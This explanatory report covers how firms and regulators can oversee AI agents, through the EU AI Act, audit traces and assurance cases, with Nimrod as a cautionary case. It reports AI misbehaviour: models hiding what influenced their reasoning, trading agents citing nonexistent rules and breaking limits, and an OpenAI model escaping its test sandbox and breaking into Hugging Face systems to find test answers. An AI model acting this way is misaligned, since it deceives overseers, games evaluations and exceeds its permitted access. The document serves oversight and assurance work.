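Companies that provide high-risk systems must design them to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. More autonomous systems need stronger oversight. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be long enough to investigate a near miss on a power grid, but it would be far too short for a dispute over a contract clause.

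The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Linklaters reported early in 2026 that the European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027. A utility that plans to deploy an agent has to confirm which date applies to its system.

The utility also has to decide whether its agent is a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property. An agent that shuts down a town's power station to save money does not protect any of these, so it might fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its decision could remove the town's safety margin. A simulation gate would protect the grid, but it may not count as AI if it is built from ordinary power-flow code. The high-risk rules might then cover neither the agent nor the gate.

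In the United States, older rules written for people limit what an agent may do. Mandatory reliability standards require grid companies to staff certain control-room positions with certified operators, and software cannot earn the certificate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and allows only licensed operators to handle the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Under these rules, an operator can still follow an agent's bad advice, but it is clear that the operator made the decision.

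In a 2024 paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators advised developers to consider both the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy. For other operational technology, the main official advice is the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners.

### What a usable trace contains

To settle any of these claims, somebody has to reconstruct what the agent did. Mills wants regulators and consumers to be able to see an agent's actions, the authority for them and the results. The table shows what that would require for the house buyer's trade.

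| Part of the trace | What the firm should store | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The customer's instructions and limits, with the date of every change | She set the 10% limit before the trade |
| Versions | The model, harness, prompt, settings and any policy documents in use | Which harness release condensed the notes |
| Inputs | The exact text the model received, including summaries and search results | The rumour was there and the limit was not |
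| Action | What the model proposed, what software changed and what the firm sent | The $30,000 order went out unaltered |
| Approvals | Who or what approved the action, when, and what they saw | The customer had switched off approval, and software checked only her balance |
| Outcome | Confirmation from outside the agent, such as the exchange's record | The price she paid and the later loss |

If any row is missing, one of the companies can escape blame. Without the exact inputs, for example, the developer could say that its harness passed on the limit and the model ignored it, while the provider could say that the harness never passed it on.

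In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged every tool call, but an audit found that nobody could match the logs to the applicants' cases. The agents had also been using an out-of-date policy, so they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The team did not find either fault by attacking the system in tests. Guda and colleagues conclude that a firm should be able to reconstruct any decision from a single case number.

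They had to add this ability themselves, because most agent software keeps logs for debugging but no records that could help justify a decision to a customer. In their system, one agent fetched documents, another reasoned about them and a third combined the results. They had to record the messages between the agents because a log of each model's calls would not show which document had influenced the outcome.

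A broker that accepts customers' own agents can record the orders it receives, but the agents' instructions and inputs may exist only on the developer's servers or the customer's computer. Mills notes that the Model Context Protocol, which Robinhood uses to connect outside agents, lacks strong guarantees of identity, a clear structure for mandates and strong audit standards.

The firm should keep its own copy of the trace where the agent can't edit it. Complete traces may contain bank details or privileged legal advice, so the firm has to restrict who can read them and must delete them when it no longer needs them.

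### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

The agent can't reliably tell the broker why it bought the shares, because it can't reliably access the calculations that produced the order. If asked, it might reply that it judged a takeover likely and considered the position suitable for her goals, but it would be writing a plausible answer to a new question. Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is more useful, but it can also omit what influenced the decision.

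In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models may give fuller explanations, but a reader still couldn't tell from an explanation alone what it had left out.

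Trading agents have shown similar problems. DXRG's agents, for example, cited rules that did not exist. A US lender that refuses credit must accurately describe the factors it considered, so a false explanation can itself break the law.

The broker can get better evidence by running the decision again. Suppose it gives the same model the stored inputs 20 times, and the agent breaks the 10% limit in 17 runs. The broker then adds the missing limit back to the notes, changes nothing else, and the agent breaks it in one run of 20. That would be strong evidence that leaving out the limit made the trade much more likely, whatever reason the agent gave. The test needs the exact inputs and the same model version, so it becomes impossible once the provider retires that version. It also cannot prove what happened inside the model on the day, only what tends to cause such a trade.

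### Broad principles or specific requirements

Britain mostly relies on broad duties, such as acting to deliver good outcomes for customers, while the AI Act sets specific requirements, such as logging and human oversight. The case for broad duties is that nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance. A duty to avoid foreseeable harm might cover a harness that drops a limit from its notes, which a rule about order sizes would not address. Technology also changes faster than rules. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models during a review that took less than a year, and a rule requiring a fixed score on a particular benchmark would probably have been out of date before he finished.

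Specific requirements can also fail, because a firm may confirm that its existing controls work without noticing that one is missing, as Knight Capital did under the market access rule.

However, a broad duty often becomes clear only after someone has lost money and a regulator or court has ruled. Until then, a careful broker may spend heavily on testing while a competitor does far less and claims to meet the same standard. Firms told Mills that they supported the existing principles but asked for clearer guidance on how to comply. Specific rules also help customers, because it is easier to show that a broker failed to keep a required record than that it failed to take reasonable steps.

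Specific requirements seem most useful for safeguards that should stay the same whichever model a firm uses. A regulator could require every broker to store the customer's mandate, enforce her numerical limits in software, identify the agent behind each order and let her revoke its authority at once. Broad duties are better suited to questions such as whether an agent's strategy was appropriate for someone saving for a house, where a fixed rule would often give the wrong answer. Mills proposes a similar combination. He wants a principles-based framework with minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including verifiable mandates with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke them.

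## Assurance cases for three bounded deployments

Regulators mostly leave firms to decide how much evidence is enough before deploying an agent. An assurance case sets out that decision so that others can challenge it. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, and engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. A firm that writes one for an agent soon finds out which of its claims have little evidence.

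### How a case fits together

Suppose a broker claims that its agent never buys a share if the purchase would take that holding above 10% of the account. The claim needs conditions, for example that the account has no borrowed money and that the price data are current. The argument is that software calculates what the holding would be after each order and blocks any order that would exceed the cap. The evidence is test results for that software.

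This argument is incomplete because it works only if every order passes through the software. Knight Capital had automated controls on its total exposure, but they were not linked to the account that received its unwanted shares. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend making each step deductive where possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. For this argument, the broker would have to add a separate claim that no order can reach the market by another route, and find evidence for it.

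Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could invalidate the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a record of a purchase that took a holding to 14%. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence for the claim. If the broker ran its tests on last year's software, the claim may still be true, but the tests are no longer good evidence for it. The broker has to answer each doubt, change the system, or openly accept any residual doubt.

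Good evidence also has to be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby give a measure of this:

weight = (chance of the evidence if the claim is true − chance if it is false) ÷ (sum of the two chances)

Evidence with a weight near 1 is strong, evidence with a weight near 0 is worthless, and evidence with a negative weight counts against the claim. By this measure, a human approval can be very weak evidence. Testers of Claude Code approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If they also approved every safe command, the weight of an approval would be 0.14 ÷ 1.86, or less than 0.1. The automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands, so on the same assumption its approval would have a weight of 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers like these, which are only as reliable as the estimates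 behind them.

### From nuclear reactors to AI models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the 1970s engineers began to require an explicit argument that a system's design and tests together made it safe. In the 1990s they developed standard notations, including Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), for drawing that argument as a tree of claims and evidence. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN.

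*Safety Cases* (2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the method for the most capable AI models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included it in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that these AI cases are mostly arguments, made just before release, that tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft engineers argue mainly from design decisions made throughout development and use test flights as only part of their evidence.

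In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

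A developer's assurance case covers the general dangers of a model, so it can't show that a particular firm's agent drafts sound contracts. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a ledger in which evidence about an agent from one deployment doesn't count towards another. This is strict, since a good record elsewhere is surely some evidence, but it is a sensible default when the prompt, tools and users all differ.

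### Three cases side by side

The three deployments below are invented, and a person approves the agent's work in each. The numbers are illustrative.

A law firm uses an agent to draft software subscription contracts from a client questionnaire and the firm's approved clauses. A broker's agent keeps a saver's portfolio of eight index funds near a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds. It can't borrow or withdraw money, and it can trade at most 10% of the portfolio a month. A grid company's agent recommends which switches to open and close, and in what order, when a crew needs to work on a line. It can read data but has no credentials for the equipment.

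| | Contract drafting | Portfolio rebalancing | Grid switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Fewer than 1 in 100 contracts that leave the firm have a serious error, meaning one that gives the client much less than it asked for | The agent trades only within limits that the saver has confirmed and that suit her needs | Every plan the operator carries out leaves the grid able to survive the loss of any one element, and no plan puts power on a line where people are working |
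| Supporting claims | The questionnaire covers what the client wants if things go wrong; the agent does not alter approved clauses; lawyers catch at least 95% of serious errors; no draft leaves without a lawyer's release | The limits reflect when she needs the money and what loss she can bear; software blocks any order outside them; it uses current holdings and counts pending orders; the broker can halt the agent | Fixed software tests each step against every single failure; ratings, readings and switch positions match the real grid; the operator checks with the crew by phone; the agent cannot change protective relays |
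| Evidence that exists | The best agents meet about 96% of criteria in tests, but about three quarters of their documents miss something; software can compare clauses word for word and block sending | Agents left to respect a cap on their own often broke it; ordinary software can enforce one, and testers can check that software | Solvers calculate flows accurately; one simulation gate blocked every unsafe command when its data were right, but accepted 30% when true line ratings were 20% lower than its records |
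| Evidence that is missing | Error rates for this type of contract, for agents and for human drafters; the share of serious errors that the firm's lawyers catch | Whether the limits that savers confirm match their needs; how agents on the platform would act together in a crash | How often this grid's records are wrong; tests with operators under control-room conditions |
| Approval ends if | A second lawyer redoes 50 contracts chosen at random and finds two or more serious errors | Any order reaches the market outside a limit, or the saver's plans change and she has not confirmed new limits | A crew finds a switch in a different position from the records, or measured and calculated flows differ by more than a set amount |

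All three approvals also lapse when the vendor changes the model, until the firm has retested the agent.

### Where each case is weakest

The contract case depends on how often lawyers catch serious faults in drafts, which nobody has measured. If a quarter of the faulty drafts had a serious fault, nearly one draft in five would contain one, and lawyers would have to catch about 95% of them to meet the target of one in 100. Showing this catch rate with 95% confidence would require them to catch about 60 planted errors in a row. Doctors and programmers did far worse than that in experiments, although lawyers reviewing a familiar contract might do better.

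Narrowing the agent's task would help more than urging the lawyers to concentrate. If the agent could choose only among approved clauses and only one draft in 50 had a serious error, the lawyers would need to catch only half of those errors. The firm's sample of 50 contracts is a modest safeguard. If the true error rate after review were 5%, the firm would detect the problem about 72% of the time. If the rate were 1%, it would stop the agent unnecessarily about 9% of the time.

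For the portfolio, the mechanical claims are strong. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the monthly cap on trading holds the saver's costs to 0.12% of her portfolio a year, even if the trades are pointless. The claim that the limits suit her is weak. Suppose she plans to spend most of the money on a new roof next spring and share prices fall by 30%. A portfolio with 60% in shares would lose about 18%, even if bonds held their value and every order was within the limits. A broker could ask when she needs the money and show her the loss in dollars, which is easier to judge than a percentage in shares. She might still misjudge how she would feel about losing $18,000 of her $100,000.

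The records are the weakest part of the grid case. If the agent's and the gate's simulations use the same line ratings and switch positions, the grid company should count a plan's passing both as one piece of evidence, not two.

Inspecting a random sample of equipment would help, but it would not be enough. If 300 randomly chosen switches all matched their records, the rule of three would give about 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a plan involving ten switches would still have nearly a 10% chance of including a wrong record. Staff therefore need to confirm the position of every switch in each plan by a method that does not use those records.

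### If the agent may act without approval

The portfolio case changes least, because most of its claims rest on software. The saver's approval was weak protection, since she saw the proposed trades but not the agent's decisions to wait. Without it, the broker needs other ways to detect faults. Software should block trades based on out-of-date account data, because delayed data led one test agent to place the same order several times. The broker also needs an automatic halt when many customers' agents sell at the same time, and the saver needs a way to withdraw the agent's authority immediately.

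*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a way to tie an agent's authority to the evidence for it, designed for agents that change computing infrastructure. The agent has no standing permission to act. It proposes each action, and software outside the model issues a certificate only if the action fits current policy and evidence. The institution can revoke the certificate before the action takes place. For the saver's account, the software could automatically stop issuing certificates if she had not confirmed her limits for a year, though certificates would not make those limits more suitable.

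Checking each action separately can also miss a harmful pattern, since many small permitted trades can add up to a poor portfolio. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour, advises against relying on such checks alone. It recommends monitoring agents while they run, because an agent that plans as it goes has no complete plan to verify in advance.

The assurance case for contract drafting fails if no lawyer reads the contracts, because the agent would have to cut its serious errors almost twentyfold by itself, and no published result suggests that current agents can. A firm could defend sending contracts unread if software inserted approved text exactly and checked every name, date and amount, but an ordinary template program could then do most of the job.

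The grid company also can't defend unapproved switching on this evidence. The operator's phone call to the crew is the only listed check that doesn't depend on the records. Protective relays can't replace this call, because a relay disconnects a line after a fault begins, which may be too late for someone touching it. CISA and its partners also advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such settings.

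### Why nobody can certify the two gaps closed

The roof that the saver didn't mention is an example of the requirement gap, the difference between the written specification and what people want. The wrong switch position is an example of the model gap, the difference between the assumed world and the real one. A firm can narrow both gaps, but Krentsel and colleagues give separate reasons why it can't prove that either is closed.

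To certify that the requirement gap is closed, somebody would have to show that the specification allows exactly what the responsible people would accept in every possible situation. But a company may not realize that it wants human approval for large refunds until an agent pays its first four-figure one. Software that predicts people's judgements does not solve the problem, because it could match every past judgement and still be wrong about the next. People's wishes also change and can conflict.

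The model gap is hard to assess because a firm can check its description of the world only against a fuller description, which might also leave something out. Real-world testing avoids this problem, but only for the conditions that occur during the test. Many important conditions, such as a blackout, are too dangerous or expensive to create for a test, and others will not exist until later.

An incident in July 2026 shows the harm an unchecked assumption can cause. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model exploited a previously unknown flaw in its test environment and reached the internet. It then broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The evaluators had assumed that the environment was isolated. Krentsel and colleagues recommend writing down such assumptions and monitoring each one that matters, so that an alarm goes off when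 one is false, before the system visibly does anything wrong. In the grid case, comparing measured and calculated flows provides this kind of monitoring.

They allow exceptions for tightly bounded problems. An 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and its designers can state the correct output for each. Both gaps can therefore be closed for the correctness of its output, though not for how hot the circuit gets. The arithmetic in a trading cap comes close to this, but the result also depends on prices and holdings that may be out of date. A broker gains most by basing its assurance case on such calculations and keeping the claims about the saver's wishes few and easy to find.

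### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger dating from the aircraft's design and modifications decades earlier. Yet a safety case finished in March 2005 had concluded that the aircraft was safe. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

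Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led that inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later described the safety case's failings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Staff at the Nimrods' home base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. When officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the fatal one.

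People working on the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Because they had already assumed the conclusion, preparing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms. People assessing an agent with a long clean record are prone to the same confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes.

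Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", and he found it in military safety cases generally. Their writers tended to argue that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. He also warned that a GSN diagram starts from the desired conclusion, and that an elaborate one gives false comfort. A law firm could make the same mistake by listing "a lawyer reviews every draft" as evidence and attaching a log of signatures, without ever measuring how many errors the lawyers catch.

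He considered safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence has since reviewed and rejected risk cases. His advice about who should write the cases is still good, because a control-room operator knows which records are usually out of date and an agent's vendor probably does not.

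### Independent challenge, open doubts and revision

People who run a system know it best, but they may also want approval for it, so somebody else has to challenge their case. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the British government set up a military aviation authority after the Nimrod inquiry. Bloomfield and Rushby consider diligent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but note that these reviewers usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive.

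On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors work on site in an environment that OpenAI provides, so their conclusions depend partly on what the company lets them see.

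The firm can also challenge its own assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a countercase, the best available argument that the top claim is false. For the contract agent, a lawyer would try to show that more than one contract in 100 contains a serious error, and would probably look for omissions that reviewers had no reason to notice. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each doubt with its severity, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for raising or dismissing it, so that a later reviewer can follow the firm's reasoning.

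*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that reports the number of doubts resolved out of the total, which is a poor substitute for weighing how serious each doubt is. A team that had resolved six of ten doubts could add 30 trivial ones, resolve them all, and report 36 of 40. The score would rise even if one of the four doubts still open was that nobody had checked whether the crew was on the line.

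A doubt that is tolerable in one deployment may be unacceptable in another. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through an example in which monitoring is supposed to detect every new cyberattack within a day. The paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor because it concerns late detection rather than missed attacks. Finding a misplaced trade a day late might cost a saver a few dollars, but late detection would not protect a crew working on a live power line.

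Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases, which he says have bad effects on how developers think. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout a system's life. They are describing good practice, however, and practice can be bad, as it was with Nimrod. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for their stricter method without testing whether it prevents accidents. A firm that doesn't have time for both should measure how many errors its reviewers catch rather than draw an elaborate diagram.

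Even a careful case will be wrong somewhere, so the firm has to revise it after incidents. Krentsel and colleagues advise preserving the evidence, then finding whether the fault was in the system, the requirements, the assumptions or the tests. The firm corrects whichever was wrong, tests again and restores the system gradually, with stated conditions for stopping.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company followed much of this procedure with a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged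 the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about, so they are weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.
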